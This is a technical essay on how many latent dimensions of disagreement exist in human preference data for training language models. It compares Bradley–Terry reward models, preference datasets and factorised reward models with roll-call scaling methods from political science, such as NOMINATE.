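# Latent dimensions of disagreement in human preference data for training AI systems

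## Preference data and what counts as a dimension of disagreement

Large language models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. A later stage uses preference data to teach them which answers people prefer. Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a rater judged better. Most raters are paid workers, but a rater can also be a reward model (a model that has learned from earlier choices to score responses) or a language-model judge (a language model instructed to compare or grade responses). A prompt together with two responses is called a preference pair.

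Raters often disagree about which of the same two responses is better. Sometimes one rater was careless, or the responses were so close that anyone might have chosen either. Sometimes the raters have lasting differences in taste, such as a preference for long or short answers. For lasting differences, it makes sense to ask how many separate scales are needed to describe them, as political scientists do when they use recorded votes to place legislators on a few scales. The number matters to anyone who wants a model to suit more than one kind of user, because a few choices may be enough to place a new user on a single scale but not on thirty.

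### From many choices to one score

The standard use of preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early version at OpenAI in unusual detail. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. For each post, hired raters compared pairs of summaries drawn from several sources, including the current model, earlier versions of it and the poster's own summary. A rater first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

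In the second step, the team built the reward model from a language model that could already summarise. They added an output layer that produces a single number and trained the model until that number tended to be higher for the summary the rater had chosen. In the third step, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarising model so that its summaries received high scores from the reward model. They subtracted from each score a penalty that grew as the summarising model moved further from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

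When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their labels, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) places this step between collecting the choices and training the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the preferences without a separate reward model, but the labels still have to be combined. Majority voting produces the same label whether the raters split three to one or agree four to nil.

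Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* with responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, it gives the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

Here *r* is the score. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen with probability 73%, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−gap)) over all pairs, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

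In the formula, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to the score therefore leaves every probability unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Preference data also can't show how generous a rater is in general, because a rater who thinks well of every response to a prompt makes the same choices as one who thinks badly of them all, provided both rank the responses in the same order with the same gaps.

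The formula also has no symbol for the rater. Suppose ten raters judge one pair and six choose the first response. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 6/4, about 0.41. Ten undecided raters, each with a 60% chance of choosing the first response, would lead to the same gap as six raters who always choose it and four who never do, so a single score can't distinguish the two groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that training on averages serves an "average user" who may match no real person. This objection is strong for the split group but weak for the undecided one, because the undecided raters all have the same preferences and the average describes each of them well enough.

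### Raters by pairs

Preference data can be arranged as a table in which each row is a rater, each column is a preference pair, and each cell records which response that rater chose. Most cells are empty because each rater sees only a small share of the pairs. A table of roll calls, the recorded votes of a legislature, is far fuller because most members vote on most bills. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has 227 raters, 10,461 pairs and four labels on each pair, so only four of the 227 cells in each column are filled, or less than 2%.

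Behind the choices lies a second table that nobody observes. It holds the score each rater would give each response, and it has no gaps. These scores are latent variables: quantities that a statistical model infers from what it can observe. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the hidden table for *N* raters and *M* responses as a product:

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}$$

Each of the *B* rows of the matrix **R** is a basis score, which is one way of scoring all *M* responses. The matrix **W** holds *B* weights for each rater. A rater's score for a response is the weighted sum of the basis scores for that response, and a model of this form is called a factorised reward model. The rank of the table of raters' scores is the smallest *B* for which the product of **W** and **R** reproduces the table exactly.

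A low rank greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With 1,000 raters and 10,000 responses, the hidden table has ten million scores. If its rank is 3, 30,000 basis scores and 3,000 weights reproduce the whole table, and once the basis scores are known, adding a rater takes only three more weights. But a language model can produce practically any text, so there are too many possible responses to list basis scores for each one. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the list with a function that computes basis scores from the text of the prompt and response.

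A dimension of disagreement is an independent direction in which raters' scores differ from one another. A direction is independent if it can't be produced by rescaling and adding the others. The number of dimensions is the rank of the matrix of raters' scores after subtracting the average over all raters. Without that subtraction, the rank also includes whatever the raters have in common.

### Three features, one dimension

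An example with invented numbers makes the difference plain. Four raters score responses on accuracy, length and warmth. These are response features: ways in which two responses can differ, whether or not anybody disagrees about them. Each rater's score is a weighted sum of the three, with these weights:

| Rater | Accuracy | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
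| Ines | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Paul | 2 | −2 | −1 |

All four raters value accuracy equally but disagree about length. Ruth and Omar like long answers, while Ines and Paul like short ones. Each rater's weight on warmth is half their weight on length, so they split the same way on warmth.

Now show them four preference pairs. In the first pair, one response is a unit more accurate than the other and otherwise the same. In the second it is a unit longer, in the third a unit warmer, and in the fourth it is all of these at once. The table gives each rater's score gap in favour of that response:

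| Rater | More accurate | Longer | Warmer | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Omar | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ines | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paul | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtract the average from each column and this remains:

| Rater | More accurate | Longer | Warmer | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
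| Ines | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Paul | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Every row is the same pattern (0, 1, 0.5, 1.5) multiplied by one number: 2 for Ruth, 1 for Omar, −1 for Ines and −2 for Paul. One number per rater accounts for all the differences between them, so there is one dimension of disagreement. Accuracy has dropped out because the raters don't differ on it, although it matters as much as anything in their choices. Length and warmth are separate properties of a text, but a rater's view of one is enough to work out their view of the other.

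Changing one cell would add a second dimension. If Omar still liked long answers but disliked warm ones, with a weight of −0.5 for warmth, a single number per rater could no longer reproduce the rows, even though the responses were the same.

Raters can also disagree because of noise, so a single round of labels can't show whether two people who chose differently have different tastes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ruth's gap of 1 in favor of the warmer response means she picks it 73% of the time. A second rater with exactly her tastes would do the same, yet the two would make different choices 39% of the time. Omar and Ines, whose tastes are opposite but mild, would agree 47% of the time.

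The gaps in the example have rank 2 before the subtraction and leave one dimension after it. The same loss of one occurs whenever the weights of every rater sum to one, as Bose and colleagues require. The last weight is then fixed by the others, and rater *i*'s scores become

$$\mathbf{p}_i = \mathbf{R}_B + \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} w_{ib}\,(\mathbf{R}_b - \mathbf{R}_B)$$

The first term is the same for every rater, so subtracting the average removes it. That leaves only *B* − 1 weights that can vary between raters, so a model with *B* basis scores and weights that sum to one has at most *B* − 1 dimensions of disagreement. The example fits this form with two basis scores, Ruth's and Paul's. Omar's score is three quarters Ruth's and one quarter Paul's, and Ines's is one quarter Ruth's and three quarters Paul's. An ordinary reward model has one basis score, so it has no dimensions of disagreement.

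The figure is an upper limit. If all raters have the same weights, there are no dimensions of disagreement, however many basis scores the model has. If the weights don't have to sum to one, *B* basis scores can give up to *B* dimensions. One of those dimensions can then come from a rater who only chooses more consistently than the rest. That rater has larger score gaps on every pair, so subtracting the average leaves a remainder that looks like a difference of taste.

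### The main datasets

How much of the structure of disagreement can be recovered depends on how the raters and pairs overlap. Several raters have to judge the same pairs before their disagreement is directly visible, and each rater has to judge many pairs before we can see whether that rater's choices follow a consistent pattern. The data also need rater identities to show which choices came from the same rater.

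In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider that the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a survey profile of the rater. Each rater judged only a few items, and Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that no two raters judged the same item. Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), mixes prompts that the raters wrote with prompts that many raters share. Its raters, in five countries, pick one response out of four, which yields three preference pairs by matching the winner with each of the others.

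In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts compare each pair of responses, and *RE-PO* (2025) confirms that the release includes rater identifiers. HelpSteer2 raters instead score each response separately for helpfulness and four other attributes, so a preference between two responses has to be derived from their scores. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it when the first three scores were far apart. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another and removed about a tenth of the samples because the raters still disagreed too much. This filtering makes sense for training a clean reward model, but it discards part of the evidence needed to study disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, later released the individual labels, including those for the high-disagreement samples.

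The Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues are known as Reddit TL;DR. Most pairs have a judgment from only one rater, though 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. Some raters judged far more pairs than others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reports 5,373 comparisons in the training portion from the fifth-busiest rater alone. Bose and colleagues keep the 40 raters with at least 50 labels and report an average of about 4,000 pairs each, or about 160,000 labels in total. The original description gives only 64,832 comparisons, so the two counts evidently cover different sets of comparisons.

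Unlike the other datasets, *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses ten reward models as raters. Each model scored eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts, so no scores are missing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats each reward model's preferred response as a vote. *PersonalLLM* also simulates users by taking randomly weighted sums of the ten scores. Because each user's weights sum to one, the simulated users can disagree along at most nine dimensions, however many there are among real people.

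In the table, the averages for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from dividing the number of labels by the number of raters.

| Dataset | Raters | Choices per rater | Overlap | Identities published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Median 19 | None; one rater per prompt | Yes, with profiles |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median 67 | 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters | Yes |
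| MultiPref | 227 people | About 184 on average | Four raters per pair | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people | Roughly 35 pairs on average | Three to five raters per pair; the same raters rarely meet again | Not in the main release |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 people with at least 50 labels | About 4,000 on average | Mostly one rater per pair, plus a shared pool | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | All 83,216 responses scored | Complete | Yes; the models are public |

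## How scaling models place legislators on a few dimensions

Political scientists use scaling models to turn a table of roll-call votes (yeas and nays) into a position for each legislator on a few dimensions. Duncan MacRae published a pioneering study of the US House of Representatives in 1958, and Carroll (2023), in *Ideal Point Estimation*, lists dozens of methods developed since. Most of these methods assume that each legislator has an ideal point, the policy they would like best, and tends to vote for whichever option is nearer to it.

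In *NOMINATE and American Political History*, Everson, Valelly and Wiseman give the example of a moderate hawk who would like to spend $300 billion on defence. This legislator prefers $250 billion to $200 billion, but thinks $400 billion is foolish. They hardly care whether the figure is $299 billion or $301 billion, so their vote between those two could go either way. They will occasionally even vote for an option clearly further from $300 billion, for reasons unrelated to defence, so the model needs a random element.

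### From distances to votes

Put the legislator's ideal point at θ on a line. Let ζ be the policy that follows from a yea and ψ the policy that follows from a nay. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, write the legislator's utility, or how much they value each outcome, as minus the squared distance plus a random term:

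$$U_{\text{yea}} = -(\theta-\zeta)^2 + \eta, \qquad U_{\text{nay}} = -(\theta-\psi)^2 + \nu$$

The legislator votes yea when the first utility is at least as large as the second. Expand both squares and subtract, leaving the random terms aside for a moment. Each square contains θ², so it cancels:

$$-(\theta-\zeta)^2 + (\theta-\psi)^2 = 2(\zeta-\psi)\,\theta - (\zeta^2-\psi^2)$$

What remains is a straight line in θ. Seo and colleagues draw the random terms from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two Gumbel terms follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. If σ(*x*) stands for 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) and *s* for the amount of noise, then

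$$P(\text{yea}) = \sigma(\beta\theta - \alpha), \qquad \beta = \frac{2(\zeta-\psi)}{s}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\zeta^2-\psi^2}{s}$$

This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate people's abilities from their answers to test questions. In a test, θ is a student's ability and β measures how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. In a legislature, β is large when the two options are far apart or the noise is small, and its sign shows which option is further to the right. The ratio α/β is the midpoint between the options, where a legislator is equally likely to vote either way.

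Suppose the current policy is at −0.2, a bill would move it to 0.6, and *s* is 0.5. Then β is 3.2, α is 0.64 and the midpoint is 0.2. A legislator at 0.5 has βθ − α = 1.6 − 0.64 = 0.96, which gives a 72% chance of voting yea. For a legislator at −0.5, the chance is 10%.

With several dimensions, each position becomes a list of coordinates, and βθ becomes β·θ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) describes a space with an economic and a social axis, where positive numbers are conservative. Someone at (−1.5, 3.2) would prefer liberal economic policies and conservative social ones. The ideal point θ stays the same from vote to vote, while α and β change with the options being voted on.

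### The same formula for a preference pair

A choice between two responses fits the same model. Place rater *i* at θᵢ and the responses at **z**₁ and **z**₂ in one space. Let the rater's score for a response be minus the squared distance to it, plus a quality *q* that all raters see in the same way. The score gap is then

$$r_i(y_1)-r_i(y_2) = \boldsymbol\beta\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_i - \alpha, \qquad \boldsymbol\beta = 2(\mathbf{z}_1-\mathbf{z}_2), \qquad \alpha = \|\mathbf{z}_1\|^2 - \|\mathbf{z}_2\|^2 - (q_1-q_2)$$

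The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap into the probability σ(β·θᵢ − α), where β is proportional to the difference between the responses and α includes everything that affects all raters alike. Subtracting the average of β·θᵢ − α over raters removes α and leaves β·(θᵢ − θ̄), where θ̄ is the average ideal point. If ideal points have *D* coordinates, the table of these remainders has rank at most *D*. The rank equals *D*, giving *D* dimensions of disagreement, when the raters' ideal points spread out in every direction and the differences between paired responses also cover every direction.

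The four invented raters fit on a single line, with Ruth at 2, Omar at 1, Ines at −1 and Paul at −2. The pair that differs only in length has β = 1 and α = 0, and the pair that differs only in warmth has β = 0.5 and α = 0. The pair that differs only in accuracy has β = 0 and α = −2, which requires the quality term. Without that term, two options with β = 0 would sit at the same point, so α would also be 0. Roll-call models can include such a term too. Marble and Tyler point out that if the random preferences don't average to zero, α simply shifts.

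Preference data requires a different way of fitting the model. A researcher can estimate α and β separately for each roll call from the votes of a hundred senators. Each pair in MultiPref has only four raters, far too few to estimate two numbers, so a model of preference data has to estimate β from the text of the responses, as some reward models with ideal points do.

### NOMINATE, Bayesian models and optimal classification

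Clinton's *A Brief Primer on Ideal Point Estimates* explains that scaling methods differ in how utility falls with distance from a legislator's ideal point and in how they treat the random part of utility. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced the best-known method, NOMINATE, in 1985. Its utility curve is bell-shaped, so it flattens far from the ideal point.

The difference matters for extreme legislators. With the bill at 0.6 and the current policy at −0.2, as before, squared distances give the bill an advantage, before noise is added, of 1.28 for a legislator at 1 and 4.48 for a legislator at 3. The legislator at 3 is therefore all but certain to vote for it. With the bell curve exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance, the advantage is 0.44 for the legislator at 1 but only 0.05 for the legislator at 3, who finds both options so poor that the choice between them hardly matters. In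 one dimension, though, neither curve can describe a vote in which both extremes vote together against the middle.

*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of NOMINATE that can estimate the parameters of the bell-shaped utility function together with the legislators' positions, instead of fixing the curve's exact shape in advance. Carroll also lists a later version, alpha-NOMINATE, whose utility function is a mixture of a quadratic and a bell-shaped function.

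Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, use squared distances in a Bayesian item response model. They give the random terms a normal distribution, so the cumulative normal curve, Φ, replaces the logistic one. The model starts with a range of plausible values for every ideal point and every α and β, then narrows those ranges using the votes, so each position comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Clinton and colleagues say the method works for a legislature of any size and any number of roll calls. This is useful because, according to Carroll, John Londregan showed in 2000 that standard maximum-likelihood estimates are biased unless there are many people and many choices. Seo and colleagues reduce the number of quantities to estimate by treating only the ideal points as fixed unknowns and averaging over the bills' parameters.

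Optimal classification, which Poole published in 2000, assumes no noise distribution. For each roll call, it looks for a cutting plane that puts as many yea voters as possible on one side and as many nay voters as possible on the other. In one dimension the plane is a point, and in two it is a line. The method gives no probabilities, but Carroll notes that it has advantages where legislators vote almost perfectly in line with their positions, as in the French Fourth Republic. Models that assume a noise distribution have little noise to estimate from in such cases.

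The choice of scaling method makes little difference to legislators' scores in the US Congress. Everson and colleagues report that NOMINATE scores correlate closely with Bayesian scores. Marble and Tyler fitted a fast Bayesian-style model to the Senate of 2005–2007 and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those from DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE that makes scores comparable over time.

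All models that use β·θ − α share the limitation that many different sets of positions lead to exactly the same votes. If we double every ideal point θ and halve every β, the products β·θ don't change. They also stay the same if we reverse the sign of both, which swaps left and right. In two dimensions, we can also rotate the whole space. For example, a legislator at (1, 0) and a bill with β = (2, 1) have a product of 2. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 2), the product is still 2.

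Researchers set the scale, origin and direction of the axes by convention, for example by giving the positions an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and putting a well-known conservative on the right. Jackman (2001) warns that the number of quantities to fix grows quickly with the number of dimensions. One dimension has two, a scale and an origin, while two dimensions have six and five have thirty. These conventions don't affect the number of dimensions, but they do affect the names of the axes, because an "economic" axis and a "social" axis fit the votes no better than two axes halfway between them.

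### Choosing the number of dimensions

Adding a dimension gives a model more freedom, so it nearly always fits the recorded votes at least as well as before. Researchers therefore need a way to decide when the improvement in fit justifies the extra dimension.

The oldest approach is to count correctly classified votes, where the legislator chose the option that the model makes more likely. A high percentage can mislead. If a bill passes by 90 votes to 10, guessing yea every time classifies 90% of the votes correctly. The useful figure is the gain over this majority baseline, or the share of the baseline's errors that the model removes. A model with 90% accuracy removes none of the errors if the baseline is 90%, but two thirds of them if the baseline is 70%. Everson and colleagues note that NOMINATE leaves out roll calls where the minority is smaller than 2.5%.

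Voting in Congress can be described with very few dimensions by this kind of measure. Poole and Rosenthal found that accuracy stopped improving after two. Everson and colleagues describe American politics as usually one-dimensional and at most two-dimensional, except for a brief period before the Civil War. During the New Deal, the second dimension was race. A Southern Democrat could vote for liberal economic measures and against anti-lynching laws, a combination that a single line from left to right can't represent. But James Heckman and James Snyder, using a linear model, argued in 1997 that congressional voting needs as many as eight dimensions.

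Researchers can also use a scree plot to decide how many dimensions to keep. RDocumentation's *wnominate* page (2023) lists this plot among the functions of the W-NOMINATE software. The researcher calculates the correlations between the table's columns and breaks them down into independent directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation lies along it. The researcher then plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. They usually fall steeply and then level off, and the researcher keeps the directions before the bend.

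Finding the bend by eye is subjective, so there are fixed rules for choosing the number of dimensions, but they can give very different counts. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) applied several of them to twelve sets of policy questions that Belgians answered online. Keeping every eigenvalue above a fixed threshold gave 6.4 dimensions on average. Parallel analysis, which keeps only eigenvalues larger than those from random data of the same size, gave 3.4. A rule that favours simple structures gave 2.9. All the rules were applied to the same survey answers, so a count of dimensions means little unless we know which rule produced it.

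Cross-validation tests a model on choices that were not used to fit it. The researcher hides some cells of the table, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. A dimension that only captures chance patterns in the visible cells won't improve these predictions and may make them worse.

### Constraint and dimensionality

Marble and Tyler use cross-validation to separate two ideas that political scientists had often treated as one. Dimensionality is the number of distinct shared issues that organise people's choices. Constraint is how well a person's position on those issues predicts their other choices. Even if there is only one dimension, the links between people's opinions are weak when people mostly answer for reasons of their own. For example, a fiscal conservative might support generous unemployment benefits after once being unemployed. Many scholars had taken such weak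 links as a sign that public opinion has many dimensions.

A simple calculation shows that the two can vary independently. Suppose ideal points follow a standard normal distribution in every dimension, the random term does too, and α is 0, so that the votes split evenly. Someone who knew every position exactly could then predict this share of the votes:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan\|\boldsymbol\beta\|}{\pi}$$

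Here ‖β‖ is the length of β, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. With one dimension, the accuracy is 85% when β = 2 and 56% when β = 0.2. With four dimensions and each coordinate of β equal to 1, the length is also 2, so the accuracy is again 85%. We therefore can't infer the number of dimensions from the accuracy.

Marble and Tyler measure constraint by how much more accurate the best model is than a null model with no ideal points. The null model gives everyone the same chance of choosing yea on a given question, so it accounts for how popular each answer is but not for who gives it.

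They hid about a tenth of the table's cells at a time, chosen at random. They couldn't hide a whole row, because that would leave no data for estimating that person's ideal point, or a whole column, because that would leave none for that question's α and β. In the main analysis, they divided the cells into ten groups and fitted each model ten times, hiding a different group each time, so each choice was hidden exactly once.

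In their online appendix to *The Structure of Political Choices* (2020), Marble and Tyler tested the method on simulated data with zero to five dimensions. It found the right number every time, both in tables as large as the Senate's and in tables with 1,000 people and only 20 questions. But the test was fairly easy, because every dimension had a coefficient of 1 or −1 on every question, as large as the standard deviation of the noise. A real second dimension may be much weaker, and the simulations don't show whether the method would find it.

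Marble and Tyler then analyzed real data from three surveys. In the National Political Awareness Test (NPAT), candidates state public positions before an election. In the American National Election Studies (ANES), members of the public answer questions about policy. In the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey (CCES), members of the public say how they would vote on bills that Congress voted on.

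| Data | Respondents | Questions or votes | Accuracy with one dimension | Gain over the null model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, 2005–2007 | 102 | 645 | Nearly 90% | About 20 points |
| State legislators, anonymous survey | 225 | 31 | About 83% | Over 20 points |
| Candidates, NPAT | 12,794 | 225 | About 75% | Under 10 points |
| Public, ANES 2012 | 2,054 | 28 | About 69% | 7 points |
| Public, CCES 2012 | 54,068 | 10 | 71% | 8 points |

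Marble and Tyler tried up to 25 dimensions on the Senate and ANES data and found that one was enough for both politicians and the public. Accuracy on the hidden ANES answers fell after the first dimension. Senate accuracy rose very slightly up to three dimensions, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians' preferences were much more constrained than the public's. A single dimension removed about two thirds of the null model's errors for the senators and state legislators, but only about a fifth for the public.

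The NPAT candidates look more like the public than like other politicians, and adding a second dimension raised the model's accuracy in predicting their answers by about two points. Marble and Tyler suspect that the data explain this, because researchers had to merge questions whose wording changed between states and years, and 79% of the cells are empty.

The gap between politicians and the public might have causes other than constraint. Senators vote on different questions from those in surveys, have more at stake, and are richer and better educated than most voters. Marble and Tyler tested these explanations. On the votes that the Senate shared with the CCES, one dimension raised accuracy from under 60% to nearly 90% for senators, but only from 63% to 71% for the public. When they picked 500 survey respondents to resemble senators in age, sex, education, party and income, accuracy rose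 from 63% to 79%, so social background explains part of the gap. Incentives explain little of it, since state legislators who answered a survey anonymously were still far more predictable than the public on the same questions. Party discipline may still contribute to the single dimension in roll calls, and Marble and Tyler accept that an ideal point can mix a member's own views with pressure from party and constituents.

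The method itself doesn't limit models of this type to one or a few dimensions. As evidence, Marble and Tyler point to film ratings on Netflix, where similar models didn't begin to overfit badly until they had 30 or 60 dimensions. The comparison isn't exact, because the Netflix data are ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and there are far more of them, which helps a model pick up weak dimensions.

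### The case for more dimensions in public opinion

Many political scientists think one dimension is too few to describe the views of ordinary citizens. Shawn Treier and Sunshine Hillygus argued in 2009 that many Americans have consistent economic views and consistent social views, but lean left on one and right on the other. A single scale puts them in the middle and makes them look like moderates. In *MODGIRT*, Berwick and Caughey (2025) built a multidimensional model of survey data because they consider mass preferences multidimensional in many domains.

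The evidence from outside the United States is stronger. Mongrain and Walgrave cite a study of nearly 100 countries that rarely found a single left–right scale. Economic conservatism often went with cultural liberalism, and cultural conservatism with left-wing economic views. In *Unfolding GAL-TAN*, Kurella and Rapp (2025) question whether even an economic and a cultural axis together can describe public opinion in Western Europe, and they find three to five dimensions, depending on the country.

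Mongrain and Walgrave's own data come from an online test that compared users' opinions with the parties' before the 2024 Belgian elections. The test had twelve versions, which together contained 348 different policy statements, and people completed it more than six million times. Every method of counting the dimensions gave at least two, and models with several dimensions also scored better on standard measures of fit.

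These dimensions were weak, though. In the most widely used version, the first explained 14% of the variation in answers and four together explained about 32%. The first was mostly about immigration and the second mostly about the environment, but the third and fourth mixed unrelated topics. Mongrain and Walgrave conclude that citizens' opinions have little structure, so they agree with Marble and Tyler about constraint.

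They also compare citizens with party leaders, whose answers had an average absolute correlation of 0.34 between statements, against 0.15 for citizens. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only seven leaders, all Dutch-speaking. If seven people answered two yes-or-no questions at random, the absolute correlation would average about a third. Better evidence that the leaders' answers have a real structure is that statements correlated among leaders also tend to be correlated among citizens.

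Part of the disagreement over the number of dimensions may come from differences between the countries studied. The United States has two parties that each bundle many issues together, while Belgium has many parties and no clear recent rise in polarisation. The rest is about what counts as a dimension. In *Decomposing Public Opinion*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan separate the variation in survey answers into ideology, personal idiosyncrasy and instability over time. Marble and Tyler report that these estimates attribute about a seventh of the variation to one ideological dimension, and nearly twice as much to two dimensions together. A dimension can therefore account for a noticeable share of the variation across a population without helping to predict one person's next answer.

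Marble and Tyler count only dimensions that help with such predictions. To use a second dimension, their model must estimate another coordinate for each person from at most 28 ANES answers, and the errors in that estimate can outweigh the benefit. Their result is good evidence against a strong second dimension in American opinion, but a weak one could still exist. Estimation error is likely to be a bigger problem in PRISM, where a typical rater made even fewer choices.

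## Latent-variable models fitted to preference data

Because each preference pair has so few raters, models of preference data compute the pair's position from the text of its responses. They use the same function for all pairs, so choices on one pair help predict choices on another. Families of models differ in whether they describe a rater as a list of weights, a point in a space, the output of a neural network, a member of a class, or a set of departures from the average. Each family has a setting that looks like a number of dimensions but often counts something else.

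### Factorised reward models

Three research groups published almost the same model in 2025. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call theirs a reward-feature model. In all three, rater *i*'s score for response *y* to prompt *x* is

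$$r_i(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol\phi(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,\phi_b(x,y)$$

Here φ computes the *B* basis scores, and **w**ᵢ holds the rater's weights. In LoRe, an existing reward model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the text. A matrix with *B* rows then turns the embedding into basis scores. With ten basis scores and the 643 PRISM raters in LoRe's training data, there are only about 47,000 numbers to learn.

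Nobody decides in advance what the basis scores should measure. LoRe finds φ and all the weights together, by minimising

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\mathbf{w}_i\cdot[\boldsymbol\phi(x_j,y_j^{+})-\boldsymbol\phi(x_j,y_j^{-})]\big)\Big)$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of pairs that rater *i* judged, *y*⁺ is the response the rater chose and *y*⁻ the one they rejected. When the model predicts a choice badly, training adjusts both that rater's own weights and the basis scores, which all raters share, so φ comes to measure differences that matter to many raters. Dividing by *n*ᵢ makes a rater with 50 pairs count as much as one with 5,000. PReF sums over all labels without this division, so raters who judged more pairs count for more. When the number of pairs per rater varies as much as it does in Reddit TL;DR, the two rules could recover different dimensions.

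The loss depends on the product of two unknowns, so it has many local minima, and the result can depend on the random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues start instead from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table. They then minimise the loss plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits the scale of the weights but doesn't give each basis score a fixed meaning, because the basis scores can still rotate like the axes of a roll-call model. PReF also needs several raters on the same pair. PRISM has no such pairs, so the team used language models to simulate raters until each prompt had 50 labels.

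Rater identities matter from the start of training. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices, then refitted only its last layer to each new rater. Refitting did not improve its predictions. They conclude that features learned from pooled choices miss what raters disagree about. This is plausible, because a feature that half the raters like and half dislike hardly improves pooled predictions. But they used only ten choices per rater for refitting, which may also explain the failure.

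For a new rater, all three methods keep φ fixed and fit only the rater's weights. The differences in basis scores for each pair are then known, so this is a logistic regression with *B* unknowns and no suboptimal local minima. PReF also chooses which pair to show next, picking the one for which the rater's score gap is most uncertain. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

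PReF and the reward-feature model allow any numbers as weights, while LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Each rater's score in LoRe is therefore a weighted average of the basis scores, and no rater can reverse a basis score. If one basis score favours long answers, the model needs another that favours short answers to represent a rater who prefers them. If every basis score ranks one response above another, every rater's score does too.

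Suppose Ruth's and Paul's scores are the basis for the four invented raters, as before, and a new rater, Mia, likes long and warm answers even more than Ruth does. Mia's weights are 2 for accuracy, 3 for length and 1.5 for warmth, so her scores equal 1.25 times Ruth's minus 0.25 times Paul's. LoRe doesn't allow the negative weight on Paul's scores, so its closest fit gives Mia the same scores as Ruth. A wider basis, such as two imaginary raters with length weights of 3 and −3, could represent Mia, but it would fit the original four no better, so training wouldn't favor it.

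The restriction also makes basis scores harder to interpret. Suppose raters either like or dislike length and, independently, either like or dislike warmth. The four combinations form the corners of a square. PReF can describe them with two basis scores, one for length and one for warmth. LoRe needs three, which form a triangle around the square. At least two corners of any such triangle lie outside the square, so the basis scores at those corners describe tastes more extreme than any real rater's.

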